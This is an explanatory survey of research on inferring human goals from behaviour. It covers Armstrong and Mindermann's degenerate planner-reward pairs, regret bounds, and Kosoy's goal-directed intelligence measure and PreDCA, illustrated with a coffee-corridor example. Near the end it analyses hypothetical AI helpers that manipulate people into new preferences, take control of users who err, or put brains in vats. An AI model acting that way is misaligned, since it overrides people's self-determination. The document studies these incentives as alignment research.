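If the planner is known, much less ambiguity remains. For noisily rational agents in a known environment, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that behaviour determines the reward up to a *potential*, the kind of adjustment that Rawat and Rust make by assigning a number to each state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out the ambiguity for each of the usual models of behaviour and gives exact conditions for how far a real agent can depart from a model before the inferred reward is wrong.

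### Ambiguity with ordinary human failings

Two papers from 2026 show that similar ambiguities arise even when the observer considers only ordinary human failings, not odd hypotheses such as a planner that ignores its reward function.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, considers people who choose between pairs of options. The logarithm of the odds that someone picks option i over option j is

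η + β(v_i − v_j),

where v is the value of each option, β is how much attention the person pays to the difference, and η is a default tendency, such as a habit of picking the first item listed. Suppose someone chooses espresso over instant coffee 73 per cent of the time, which makes the logarithm 1. With β equal to 1, the person may value espresso by 1 more and have no default. Or they may value instant coffee by 1 more and have a default of 2 in favour of espresso.

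Xing proves that any values fit any set of such choices, given suitable defaults. But a person without defaults never picks the worse option more often than the better one, because attention cannot be negative. Unless the choices are evenly split, they then show which option in a pair is better, but not by how much.

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a user who learns by trial and error which of several options is best. Suppose one coffee machine works 60 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, and the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. The user then perceives success rates of 80 and 65 per cent, and behaves just like an unbiased user of machines that really work that often. Biechy and colleagues prove that, if both users start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way, an observer who sees only their choices can do no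 better than guess which is which.

They also show how an observer can detect *confirmation bias*, in which a user who is more confident in an option dismisses more of its failures. The observer makes the user's favourite machine fail many times in a row and sees whether the user gives up on it, as an unbiased user would, or keeps using it. This test gives no information for some fixed biases. It also would not help Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who already knows how the person would respond to every such test and still has to choose among all possible planners.

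### The cost of acting on the wrong goal

Suppose a helper adopts a policy π based on a guess about someone's reward function. The *regret* is how much reward the helper's policy loses compared with the best one. If V(π, R) is the expected total reward of policy π under reward function R, and V*(R) is the highest total that any policy can achieve, then

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R).

For every policy π, the regret under the least favourable reward function is at least half of the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward function:

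max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R).

The proof compares each reward function R with its negative, −R. A policy's value under −R is the negative of its value under R, so its regrets under the two add up to V*(R) + V*(−R), the gap between the best and worst values any policy could achieve under R. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be at least half this gap. Choosing the R with the largest gap gives the result.

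For example, suppose a helper controls how many of the next ten minutes a person spends in the coffee room. Each minute there is worth 1 to someone who wants coffee and −1 to someone who wants to avoid it. If the helper keeps the person there for all ten minutes, the regret is 0 if the person wants coffee and 10 if they want to avoid it. Five minutes gives a regret of 5 in both cases, and no other plan has a lower worst-case regret.

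Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which proved it for robots with faulty reward sensors. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot's sensor shows the maximum reward whenever the robot stands in the shower. If the sensor could be wrong in any way, the robot has no reason to trust the reward it sees for baking cakes over the one it sees in the shower. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a related result. If an agent is rewarded for being in one of two states, without knowing which, it can do no better in the worst case than alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable reward.

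These results concern the worst case over all reward functions. A helper with good reason to think the person wants coffee could do much better on average. *No Free Lunch* theorems like these show that no method works well without assumptions, and researchers usually get around them by giving more weight to simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is their argument that this remedy fails for inferring goals.

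### Three degenerate pairs

They construct three planner-reward pairs that reproduce any policy but give no useful information about goals. For the person in the corridor, the pairs are as follows.

- *The indifferent planner with zero reward.* The planner outputs RRLR for every reward function, and every action has a reward of 0. The person wants nothing and simply walks this way.
- *The greedy planner with a reward for the actual actions.* The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function R_π gives 1 for going right in rooms 1, 2 and 4, for going left in room 3 and for staying put in room 5, and 0 for anything else. The person wants to do exactly what they do and never makes a mistake.
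- *The anti-greedy planner with the negative of that reward.* This planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 for each of the person's actual actions and 0 for the others. The person dislikes every step they take and always picks the worst action available.

A helper who accepted the first pair would have nothing to do. One who accepted the second would leave the person pacing, and one who accepted the third would try to make the person do anything other than pace.

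### Why degenerate pairs have short descriptions

Each of these pairs contains the policy and very little besides. Armstrong and Mindermann make this precise with six basic operations that a programming language should be able to express briefly:

1. Add a zero reward function to a planner.
2. Add the greedy planner to a reward function.
3. Apply a planner to a reward function to get a policy.
4. Put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function.
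5. Turn a policy π into the indifferent planner that always outputs π.
6. Turn a policy π into the reward function R_π.

Operations 3, 5 and 1, in that order, turn any compatible pair into the indifferent planner with zero reward. Operations 3, 6 and 2 turn the original pair into the greedy pair, and operation 4 then gives the anti-greedy pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if each of these three conversions, and operation 4 alone, always adds at most c bits to the length of a pair's shortest description. In such a language, each of the three degenerate pairs is within c bits of the shortest pair compatible with the person's policy, because one of the conversions turns that pair into it.

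The proof does not show that c is small. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that finding the action with the highest reward takes only a simple loop in most languages, and they leave readers to judge which values of c are reasonable. The size of c matters because, if it were 20, a pair within c bits of the shortest could have only about a millionth of the shortest pair's weight.

These three pairs are easy to rule out by hand, but others take their place. Limiting only the reward function's complexity does not exclude the first pair, and limiting only the planner's does not exclude the second. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three. But an observer could then treat the person as indifferent in rooms 1 and 2 and as greedy in the rest, and adjust the division until the complexities match. With an extra assumption, the result also extends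 to measures of complexity that count running time.

### The opposite goal

Operation 4 creates another problem. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define its negative by −p(R) = p(−R), meaning that −p reverses the sign of the reward function before planning. Applying −p to −R reverses the sign twice:

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

So if (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour, (−p, −R) is too. In a c-reasonable language, the second pair is at most c bits longer than the first. Negating the second pair gives back the first, so the second is also at most c bits shorter.

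The *intended pair*, the one most people would consider sensible, might be a wish for coffee and a planner that is perfect except for a wrong turn in room 3. In the negated pair, the person hates coffee and is nearly perfect at working against their own interests. They walk towards the coffee from rooms 1, 2 and 4, and turn away from it in room 3 only because their self-sabotage fails there. Both pairs predict the same steps, but a helper who accepted the negated pair would keep the person away from the coffee.

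The problem also affects practical attempts to learn planners. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) notes that training a model of the planner and an estimate of the reward at the same time cannot distinguish an agent that maximises a reward from one that minimises its negative. Two remedies in the paper add information that the behaviour alone does not provide. One is to train the planner on simulated optimal agents first, so that it starts out close to rational. The other is to learn the planner from tasks where the reward is already known.

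### Code lengths in a small and a large world

How much the degenerate pairs matter depends on their length relative to the intended pair. The numbers below are illustrative. In the corridor, a program that stores the person's turns in a table takes 12 bits. The intended pair takes 26 bits because it must describe the goal, how to find the shortest route to it, and the wrong turn. Making an indifferent planner from the policy and adding a zero reward takes 3 bits, making the greedy pair takes 5, and negating any pair takes 2.

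The large world is a building with a thousand rooms and an irregular layout. The person takes the shortest route to the coffee from every room except room 3. A table of directions would take at least a thousand bits, but the intended pair still takes only 26. Suppose the intended pair is the shortest program for the policy, so the degenerate pairs must contain it too. The shares below assume that no other pairs are possible.

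| Pair | Bits in the corridor | Share | Bits in the building | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 15 | 76% | 29 | 9% |
| Greedy planner, reward for actual actions | 17 | 19% | 31 | 2% |
| Anti-greedy planner, negative of that reward | 19 | 5% | 33 | 0.6% |
| Intended pair | 26 | 0.04% | 26 | 71% |
| Negated intended pair | 28 | 0.01% | 28 | 18% |

In the corridor, the indifferent pair outweighs the intended one by 2^11 (2,048) to 1. In the building, the intended pair outweighs the indifferent pair by only 8 to 1 and its negation by only 4 to 1. No observation can change these ratios, because all five pairs predict the same action in every room.

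A helper that maximises expected reward would do badly in the corridor. The indifferent pair has most of the weight but does not affect the helper's decision, because its reward is zero everywhere. The greedy pair has by far the most weight among the rest, so the helper would let the person go on pacing. In the building, the helper would lead the person to the coffee. Wanting coffee has a 71 per cent share and hating it has 18 per cent, so each moment with the coffee has an expected value of about 0.5. A near-tie is therefore less harmful than the regret bound might suggest, provided the intended pair is in front. But the helper would still be acting despite an 18 per cent chance, by its own estimate, that the person hates coffee, and watching the person could never reduce that chance.

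Near-ties also occur in physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining laws with initial conditions, but an empty beginning and a law that dictates every later event would fit the same history. If the true laws and conditions give the shortest program for that history, the alternative could contain that program and be only a few bits longer. Few people would conclude that simplicity is useless in physics, so a near-tie is not enough to discredit it as a guide to goals. But the explanations serve different purposes. A physicist who could predict every event would have achieved much of what physics aims to do, while the observer in the corridor can already predict every step and still doesn't know how to help.

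### Whether the intended pair is much longer

Armstrong and Mindermann's result is compatible with both worlds in the table. To show that simplicity favours the wrong pairs, they also need the intended pair to be much more complex than those pairs, as it is in the corridor. In Conjecture 9, they propose that for a human policy and a reasonable language, a reasonable planner-reward pair is not among the simplest compatible ones. A reasonable pair is one that agrees with human judgements about what is rational. They give three arguments for the conjecture.

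Armstrong and Mindermann first argue that any reasonable pair of planner and reward function is more complex than it seems. People tend to pay more for a box of chocolates if they have just seen a large random number, and also if they have tasted the chocolates and liked them. We easily recognise the first as a bias and the second as a preference, but a program would need to contain whatever we use to tell them apart, so it is plausible that the intended pair is long. But the policy also includes all of this behaviour, so its shortest program may be just as long, and the conjecture depends on the difference between the two lengths.

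Their second argument addresses that difference. Even someone who knew the whole policy would have to make many further choices about which actions count as mistakes, so the intended pair must contain information that the policy lacks. The earlier version of the paper turned this into a theorem, using a measure of how far each action falls short of the best immediate reward:

B(s) = R(s, π(s)) − max_a R(s, a).

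For the indifferent and greedy pairs, B is 0 in every state, and for the anti-greedy pair it is −1 in every state. For a human being, B should be complicated. Let C be an upper bound on the number of bits that each simple step, such as negating a pair, can add. The theorem assumes that describing the policy and B together takes more than 5C bits beyond describing the policy alone. Deriving both the policy and B from the intended pair adds at most C bits, so the intended pair must be more than 4C bits longer than the policy. The degenerate pairs are at most 4C bits longer than the policy, so they are shorter than the intended pair.

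One of Armstrong and Mindermann's referees called this assumption strong and unjustified, and asked for a limit on C. The referee found their reply convincing and raised the paper's score, but the published version still presents the claim as a conjecture.

The theorem is correct, but its assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion. In the building, the shortest program for the policy already contains the goal and the wrong turn, so a list of the person's mistakes takes almost no extra bits. The assumption therefore fails in the kind of case that would refute the conjecture. B is also an imperfect measure of mistakes. In the corridor it is 0 in every room even for the intended pair, because going left in room 3 loses no reward until later. A measure based on long-term reward would detect the wrong turn.

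The remaining argument is that philosophers and economists have tried for years to derive people's preferences from their behaviour without finding a simple way to do it. This is some evidence for the conjecture, because a simple method should be easier to find than a complicated one. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because nobody has ever had a complete human policy to work with, and no general method can find the shortest program for one. Physicists have not found a complete theory either, and most do not conclude that the true laws are complicated.

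A better reason to believe the conjecture, at least for people, may be that brains do not obviously consist of a reward function and a planner. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might describe how neurons work and how they came to be connected. Unlike the degenerate pairs, the intended pair would then need extra bits to specify which parts of this process count as wants and which as errors. The conjecture is much less plausible for a chess program that searches for winning moves, because the shortest description of what it does may well consist of its goal and planner. Vanessa Kosoy's reply to Armstrong and Mindermann builds on this contrast by counting a goal as real only when it is much simpler than the behaviour it explains.

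## The view that a goal is real when it is much simpler than the behaviour it explains

Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs all contain the person's whole policy, in either the planner or the reward function. Vanessa Kosoy bases a test on this. A goal must be much shorter to describe than the behaviour it explains, because a goal with an equally long description only restates the behaviour. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) argues that behaviour alone can reveal a utility function, contrary to Armstrong and Mindermann's claim.

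Asking whether a policy is optimal for some goal and some belief would not be enough to show that the goal is real, because an observer can always tailor the goal or the belief to fit the policy.

### The margin between goal and behaviour

Kosoy therefore asks how hard it is to do as well as the agent does. A policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g if there are a utility function U and a belief ζ such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

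K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g.

- *K(π′)* is the length in bits of the shortest program for the rival policy π′.
- *K(U)* is the length of the shortest program for the utility function. This program specifies a discount factor, a way of summarising the history so far as a state, and a reward for each state.
- *ζ* is the agent's prior over environments, and *ζ₀* is the universal prior.
- *D(ζ₀‖ζ)* is a relative entropy that measures how far the agent's prior is from the universal one. If ζ gives ζ₀ a share w of its weight, D is at most log₂(1/w), so a share of one eighth costs at most 3 bits. An agent that is certain of a single environment has an infinite D, which rules out completely dogmatic beliefs.
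- *g* is the margin, in bits, by which every policy that does as well must exceed the goal and the belief together.

Since π does as well as itself, g is at most K(π) − K(U) − D. The rigged goal, a utility function that rewards the agent for following π, has to specify π, so K(U) is about as large as K(π) and, by this bound, g is about zero.

In a discussion of the proposal, one reader objected that such a reward function needs only a small wrapper around the policy, so any policy can count as maximising a reward function barely longer than itself. Kosoy replied that the goal has to be substantially shorter than the policy, which a reward function containing the policy never is. The reader then asked how a policy could ever be much more complex than its goal, given that any shortening of the reward function also shortens the policy inside it. Kosoy answered that this holds only for the contrived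 reward function, and that other goals can be much shorter than the policies that pursue them.

The measure also excludes the other degenerate explanations. If the agent is assumed to want nothing, every policy does equally well, including very short ones, so there is no margin. The measure likewise excludes the explanation that a strong chess player secretly wants to lose, because the player does terribly at that goal and a very short program that gives its pieces away does better.

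Armstrong and Mindermann's negated pair was not ruled out because they allowed any planner, including one that works against its own goals. Kosoy's measure excludes such planners because it counts only success. Counting only success is an assumption about what wanting something involves. Under this assumption, the measure doesn't credit a beginner who loses every game of chess with wanting to win, because almost any policy would do just as well.

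The goal of reaching the coffee also fails this test in the corridor example. The policy "always go right" gets the person to the coffee more often than RRLR does, and takes about as few bits to describe as the goal. That leaves no margin between the two, so by this measure the four moves, one of them a mistake, are not evidence of any goal. Dennett's test gave a similar result, but because the goal adds no new predictions.

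### Why a computable optimum is a problem

Kosoy noticed an obstacle to this approach. If a program can calculate the best policy for U and ζ, then "the best policy for U and ζ" is a description of that policy. Its length is K(U) + K(ζ) plus a constant, so the policy can't be much more complex than the goal and the belief together. In the thousand-room building, for example, the shortest program for the person's complicated-looking behaviour is only slightly longer than the goal.

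Kosoy first thought that the only solution was to count computing resources as well as program length. In this bounded version, a program builds a circuit that chooses the agent's actions. A policy's complexity C combines five quantities: the length of the program, the time and memory it needs to build the circuit, and the time and memory the circuit needs to run. Each quantity is weighted, and the formula uses logarithms of the times, as Kt complexity does. C replaces K in the definition, and the prior ζ₀ gives less weight to environments with a higher C.

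Suppose it takes 500 bits to specify the goal of winning a certain board game, together with the beliefs needed to play it. A program that finds the best moves by exhaustive search is only 10 bits longer but needs 2^100 steps. If each doubling of the number of steps adds a penalty of one bit, the program's total is 610 bits. If no policy with a lower total plays as well, a perfect player has a g of 110. The bounded measure reflects how much harder it is to play the game well than to check who has won. Its value also depends on the penalty chosen for running time.

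Kosoy later realised that the unbounded version, which uses K alone, also works. The universal prior is not computable, although the hypotheses in it are. An agent that uses this prior unchanged has a D of zero, yet for suitable goals no program can calculate its best policy. The description "the best policy for U and ζ₀" then can't be turned into a program, which removes the obstacle. AIXI's policy is incomputable, so its g is infinite.

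Ordinary programs can still have a large finite g. Only finitely many programs are shorter than, say, 1,000 bits, and none of them does as well as AIXI. Some longer program comes closer to AIXI's expected utility than any of them. Every policy that matches its expected utility therefore takes at least 1,000 bits. If the goal takes 50 bits, the longer program has a g of at least 950.

Changing the reference machine changes g by at most a constant. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has no comparable guarantee, because AIXI gets the highest score even with a reference machine that makes it act stupidly.

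### A loophole for rigged beliefs

This definition does not seem to prevent an observer from also hiding the policy in the agent's beliefs, although Kosoy believed that it did. For example, a belief could assign a weight of 1/1,024 to the universal prior and the rest to an environment that rewards the agent at every step until it departs from a particular list of moves, and never afterwards. D is then at most 10 bits, however long the list is.

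With a discount factor of 0.999, an agent with this belief does worse if it departs from the list at any point in roughly the first 6,900 steps. If the moves on the list came from coin tosses, every policy that does as well as following the list must contain nearly all of those tosses. A random sequence of moves would then have a g in the thousands, although Kosoy expected chance to almost never produce a high g.

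The later version in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the *algorithmic descriptive agency measure*, closes this loophole. It takes the agent's belief to be the universal prior of some reference machine, and subtracts the length of a joint description of that machine and the utility function. A machine that strongly favours the rigged environment has the list of moves built in, so describing the machine takes about as many bits as the list. For a computable policy, g is again at most the policy's length, up to a constant. Kosoy interprets g as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its being an agent.

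### Whether a high g determines the goal

A high g shows that a policy is hard to match at some goal, but an observer also wants to know that no very different goal would explain the policy as well. Kosoy conjectured that intelligent agents have well-defined goals and beliefs. The conjecture is that for any goal U, belief ζ and small tolerance ε, there is a sufficiently high g such that if a policy has intelligence of at least g both for U and ζ and for another pair Ũ and ζ̃, then the best policy for the second pair falls short of the best policy for the first by at most ε, as measured by U and ζ. If so, the two goals may differ, but a helper who followed the best policy for the second pair would serve the first goal almost perfectly.

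One critic replied that two different utility functions can still have the same optimal policy, so the conjecture would not let anyone infer U from the agent's actions. Kosoy answered that the aim is to produce behaviour that serves the goal, not necessarily to identify it. If the observed agent already acts optimally, copying it is enough. The useful case is one where the agent does as well as its limited computing power permits and a helper has more computing power. In the same exchange, Kosoy conceded that the conjecture as formally stated is probably false, although another version might be true.

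*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes a narrower conjecture, which is also false. The conjecture is that if the observer knows the agent's prior, and the agent is AIXI for each of two utility functions, then near any possible history one function should be a rescaled version of the other. But if one sets the utility to zero after some action the agent never takes, the agent will still avoid that action.

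Excluding such cases by letting utility depend only on observations does not help either. For example, an agent might care about the length of its first unbroken run of mornings with coffee. One utility function gives a run of k mornings a value of 1 − 2^−k, and another gives it 1 − 3^−k. No rescaling turns one into the other for every k, yet if one action always makes coffee more likely, that action is always optimal under both functions.

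Neither example refutes the broader idea. In the coffee example, the policy is to repeat one action, so it has a low g, and nobody has found a similar example for a policy that no program can calculate. A helper could also choose either function without doing harm in that environment. The difference would matter in a gamble. Suppose the agent has a run of one morning and can either keep it or take an even chance of ending with no mornings or a very long run. The first function assigns 0.5 to both options. The second assigns 0.5 to the gamble and 0.67 to keeping the one morning.

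A more serious difficulty concerns *superimitation*, Kosoy's term for pursuing the same goals as another agent but significantly better. The observer can presumably infer the utility function exactly only as g approaches infinity, and an agent in that limit is already optimal, so a helper cannot improve on it. For any finite g, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out whatever the helper gains by planning better. Kosoy proposes giving the helper an advantage the original agent lacks, such as more possible actions, more observations or faster hardware. No theorem yet shows that the gains from this would exceed the errors.

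Some critics object more fundamentally that humans do not have utility functions. Kosoy replies by comparing a person's values to the centre of mass of the sun, which astronomers use successfully even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. Asking whether a machine serves someone's values also assumes that the person has values, at least approximately. These arguments answer the demand for an exact utility function, but they do not show that the approximation will be good enough to act on. Kosoy accepts that the theory may need extending to people whose preferences change or conflict.

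### PreDCA

Kosoy's *PreDCA* ("precursor detection, classification and assistance") is a procedure for AI systems based on a similar measure. An AI following it is meant to find the person it should help, infer that person's utility function from their behaviour, and pursue that function.

For an agent G with policy G*, the measure is now

g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G*)],

where π is a policy drawn at random from some distribution ξ, and U(π) is the expected utility if π takes the place of G's own policy. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the agent, g is 10. The posterior probability of each utility function is then

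P(U) ∝ 2^−K(U) × 2^g(G | U).

As in Oesterheld's formula, a short goal gets more weight, and so does one that the agent serves unusually well.

Suppose all sixteen policies for the first four rooms of the corridor are equally likely. For each goal, a policy's score is the number of those rooms from which the person would end up as the goal specifies: with the coffee, pacing between rooms 2 and 3, or permanently away from the coffee. The goals have the same illustrative lengths as before, and a rigged goal of following RRLR exactly takes 14 bits.

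| Goal | Policies at least as good as RRLR | g | K(U) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 8 of 16 | 1.0 | 5 | 49.6% |
| Pace | 3 of 16 | 2.4 | 7 | 33.1% |
| Avoid coffee | 12 of 16 | 0.4 | 6 | 16.5% |
| Follow RRLR exactly | 1 of 16 | 4.0 | 14 | 0.8% |

The person is better at pacing than at getting coffee, but getting coffee ranks first because that goal has a shorter description. Since g − K(U) is negative for every goal in the table, the person again hardly counts as an agent.

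The rigged goal scores lower here only because the corridor is so small. Suppose someone makes a million two-way choices, and a 10,000-bit program of their brain reproduces them all. Suppose also that their real goal takes 100 bits to describe, and that one random policy in 2^1,000 serves it as well as they do. That goal's score, g − K(U), is then 900. The goal of doing exactly what this person does takes slightly over 10,000 bits, but only one random policy in 2^1,000,000 satisfies it, so its score is about 990,000. An observer who used this score and treated all policies as equally likely would therefore conclude that the person's only goal is to do exactly what they do.

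Drawing the random policies from a simplicity prior solves this. The person's own policy is then drawn with probability at least about 2^−10,000, so the rigged goal has a g of at most about 10,000 and a negative score. More generally, g is at most the length of the shortest policy that does as well as the agent, up to a constant. Kosoy's original definition compares that length with the length of the goal.

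In *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*, Soto (2022) gives the example of Alice, who takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a large and varied basket. A goal that lists the four items in order fits her choices perfectly, but "pick red things" is much shorter and models her behaviour more naturally.

### How PreDCA finds the user

Before the AI can infer anyone's goal, it has to locate a person in its model of the world. PreDCA relies on *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a framework in which the AI's hypotheses describe the whole universe from outside instead of only what the AI observes. Each hypothesis covers the physical world and the outputs of programs. The AI can test whether the universe runs a given program by supposing that the program had a different output. If a robot would then have moved right instead of left, the program is running. Among the running programs,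 the AI looks for those with a high g relative to the length of their goals.

Soto describes the three steps that follow:

1. *Precursor detection.* The AI finds every agent that could have prevented it from existing. These include the person who switched it on, a cat that could have gnawed through the power cable, and distant aliens who could have invaded Earth long ago.
2. *Classification.* The AI selects the user from among these agents. One criterion is how quickly the agent and the AI can affect each other, which favours someone in the same room.
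3. *Assistance.* The AI infers the user's utility function and chooses the policy that best serves it.

The AI uses only the policy the user had before the AI began to influence them, so changing the user would not change the goal it pursues. There is also no reward signal to tamper with. A helper robot in the corridor would gain nothing by showing its camera a recording of someone pacing.

The classification step has to work even under strange hypotheses, such as the AI being inside a simulation. A simplicity prior may favour this hypothesis, and whoever runs the simulation would then be a precursor too. Kosoy at first wanted to filter out such agents with a rough scientific model of human beings, but later came to think this was unnecessary, because a convincing simulation must also include the user reacting to the AI, and that loop would still be the shortest. Kosoy acknowledges that the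 argument could fail if the simulation contains only a copy of the user too crude to count as an agent.

### Present and considered preferences

Even if PreDCA found the right person, it might infer what they want now and not what they would want after careful thought. One critic imagines two utility functions. The first values human happiness as measured by certain chemical states of the brain. The second values happiness as people would understand it if they were much wiser, and assigns no value to keeping blissful brains in vats. The first is probably shorter, while ordinary human behaviour serves both about equally well. If the first is 10 bits shorter, it gets about a thousand times the weight, and an AI that acted on it might put human brains in vats.

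Soto lists a related condition for PreDCA to succeed: serving people's present utility functions must leave room for moral development. Kosoy does not consider this a real concern, because if people want their descendants to go on thinking about ethics, that wish is itself a present preference. The reply is sound if the AI infers this wish. But people have seldom had to choose between vats and moral progress, so their past behaviour contains little evidence about the wish, and an AI that favours short goals could leave it out.

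Soto expects a preference for simpler goals to help the user, because a goal that included the user's biases and shortcomings would take longer to describe. This is plausible for a wrong turn in room 3, which the measure treats as poor performance rather than part of the goal. But the same preference also excludes from the inferred goal any detail of a person's values that makes little difference to how well their past behaviour scores.

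### Later work

By 2023 Kosoy had renamed the procedure *physicalist superimitation* and was presenting it as an informal model. Kosoy intends the definitions in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* to specify what the AI should optimise, and leaves the search for a practical algorithm until the theory is more advanced. The paper also describes a conflict between the framework and ordinary values. An agent in infra-Bayesian physicalism cannot object to a computation being run, so it would ignore a user's wish that a computation amounting to suffering never run. In a later review of the agenda, Kosoy called this conflict by far the biggest problem with the framework and reported a proposed solution.

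Since then, Kosoy has published mainly on the theory of learning. One paper studies learners that may give several answers when unsure. Another, whose first author is the researcher known as Diffractor, studies decisions in environments that the agent's models only partly describe. This work is relevant to how a limited agent could learn about a world more complex than its hypotheses, which the agenda treats as a prerequisite for the rest. Kosoy does not appear to have published a corrected version of the conjecture that a capable agent's behaviour determines its goal.

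## The view that behaviour must be supplemented, or the goal left uninferred

Kosoy tries to infer a goal from behaviour alone by defining more carefully what it takes to have one. Other researchers accept that behaviour is not enough. Some add assumptions or further evidence about the person, while others predict what the person would do without inferring a goal.

### Assumptions that people share

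People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorems apply to human observers too, so people cannot have derived these judgements from behaviour and a preference for simplicity alone. People must also share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and hope that a machine with a few of them and enough data could infer the rest.

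Suppose the person in the corridor swears whenever they turn left in room 3, and at no other time. An observer might assume that people swear exactly when they act against their own goals. This assumption rules out all three degenerate pairs, because the person makes no mistakes under two of them and makes one in every room under the third. It also rules out the negated pair, in which turning away from the coffee in room 3 is the person's only sensible action. The explanation that the person wants coffee remains. But swearing is behaviour too, and the record does not show what it means. Another observer could interpret it as delight and conclude that the turn in room 3 was the person's one success.

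Weaker assumptions may not be enough. Assuming only that people do not work against their own goals removes the negated and anti-greedy pairs. In the thousand-room building, this raises the intended pair's share from 71 to 86 per cent. In the corridor, its share stays at 0.04 per cent, because the person who wants nothing is still among the candidates.

People also agree less in hard cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. Choosing a machine's normative assumptions therefore partly means choosing whose judgement it will follow.

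### Two reasons to call in poker

Knowing how a person reaches a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice and Bob playing Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. Alice has three kings and two tens. Of the 990 pairs of cards that Bob could hold, only the two remaining tens would beat her, but he has been playing as if he had them. Alice decides to call, so they compare hands and the winner takes the money.

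Alice may call because she wants the money, or because she wants Bob and hopes to flatter him by letting him win. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, yet each can explain the call. If she wants the money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, whereas if she wants Bob, she estimates it from his confident manner and calls if it is below one half. The action is the same, but an observer who could read her algorithm could tell which goal she has.

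To infer Alice's goal from her algorithm, the observer has to know what its variables mean. Suppose the second algorithm makes Alice call when a certain number is below one half. She is trying to lose if that number is her own chance of winning, but trying to win the money if it is Bob's. A programmer's labels might show which it is, but a brain has no labels, so an observer who looks inside one has to make assumptions about what its parts represent.

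In practice, most of us could work out what Alice wants by watching her play other poker hands, such as one where she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that doing so would already rely on a great many normative assumptions.

### An observer that changes the person

A machine that infers people's goals may also be able to influence them. An advertising system might manipulate people into buying a product, for example, and then conclude that they like it.

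Armstrong and Mindermann model a machine that can either leave a person alone or replace their policy with the best policy for some new reward function, which the machine chooses. Afterwards, one explanation of the person's behaviour is that they now want something new and pursue it rationally. Another is that they want what they always wanted and the machine is forcing them to act otherwise. A sensible prior gives the first explanation only a small probability, ε. If R is the old reward function, R′ the new one and π′ the new policy, the machine expects a value of

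ε V*(R′) + (1 − ε) V(π′, R)

from changing the person. If the person is already perfectly rational, it expects V*(R) from leaving them alone.

A rational coffee drinker has ten minutes to spare, needs five of them to walk to the coffee machine, and values each minute there at 1. Leaving this person alone is therefore worth 5. The AI could make them enjoy the walk as much as the coffee. They would then behave exactly as before, which is worth 5 by the old reward function but 10 by the new one. If the new function has a weight ε of 1 per cent and the old one has the rest, changing the person is worth 0.1 + 4.95 = 5.05, so the AI changes them.

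The incentive is stronger when the person makes mistakes. Someone who starts in room 1 of the corridor never reaches the coffee, so even a machine that is certain they want coffee gains by taking control of them. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding a person as putting them in a situation where their policy has high regret. By this definition, however, a machine also overrides people by failing to make them perfectly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination.

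Kosoy's PreDCA ignores what users do under the AI's influence. This removes the AI's incentive to give people goals that are easier to satisfy, but the AI still has an incentive to take control from someone who keeps turning back in room 3.

### How wrong an assumed planner can be

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods supplement behaviour with an assumed planner. Skalse and Abate argue that this planner will always be somewhat wrong, because fully explaining how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. They therefore ask whether a nearly correct planner is enough to infer a nearly correct reward function. In the corridor example, the answer seems to depend on the error in the planner.

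Some of the observer's wrong assumptions are harmless. An observer who assumes twice the correct α in the noisily rational formula infers rewards half as large as the real ones, but the person's options keep their order. More generally, the formula treats the action a person takes most often in each room as the best one there. If the most frequent action really is the best in every room, the best policy for the inferred reward is also the best for the real reward in the same environment, even if the person's mistakes follow a different pattern from the one the formula assumes. The condition fails if, for example, the person usually turns left in room 3 by mistake.

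A wrong discount factor can do more damage. A perfectly rational person with a γ of 0.9 turns back in room 3 if each moment with the coffee is worth between 1 and about 1.11 times a moment in room 2 or 3. For a more impatient person, with a γ of 0.5, the same behaviour fits any value between 1 and 2. Suppose the impatient person's real value is 1.9, and a helper who assumes a γ of 0.9 must choose for them between staying in room 3 for good and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the coffee room for good and a 40 per cent chance of an empty room for good. The gamble is worth an average of 1.14 per moment to the person, compared with 1 for staying, but the helper values it at no more than 0.67 and rejects it.

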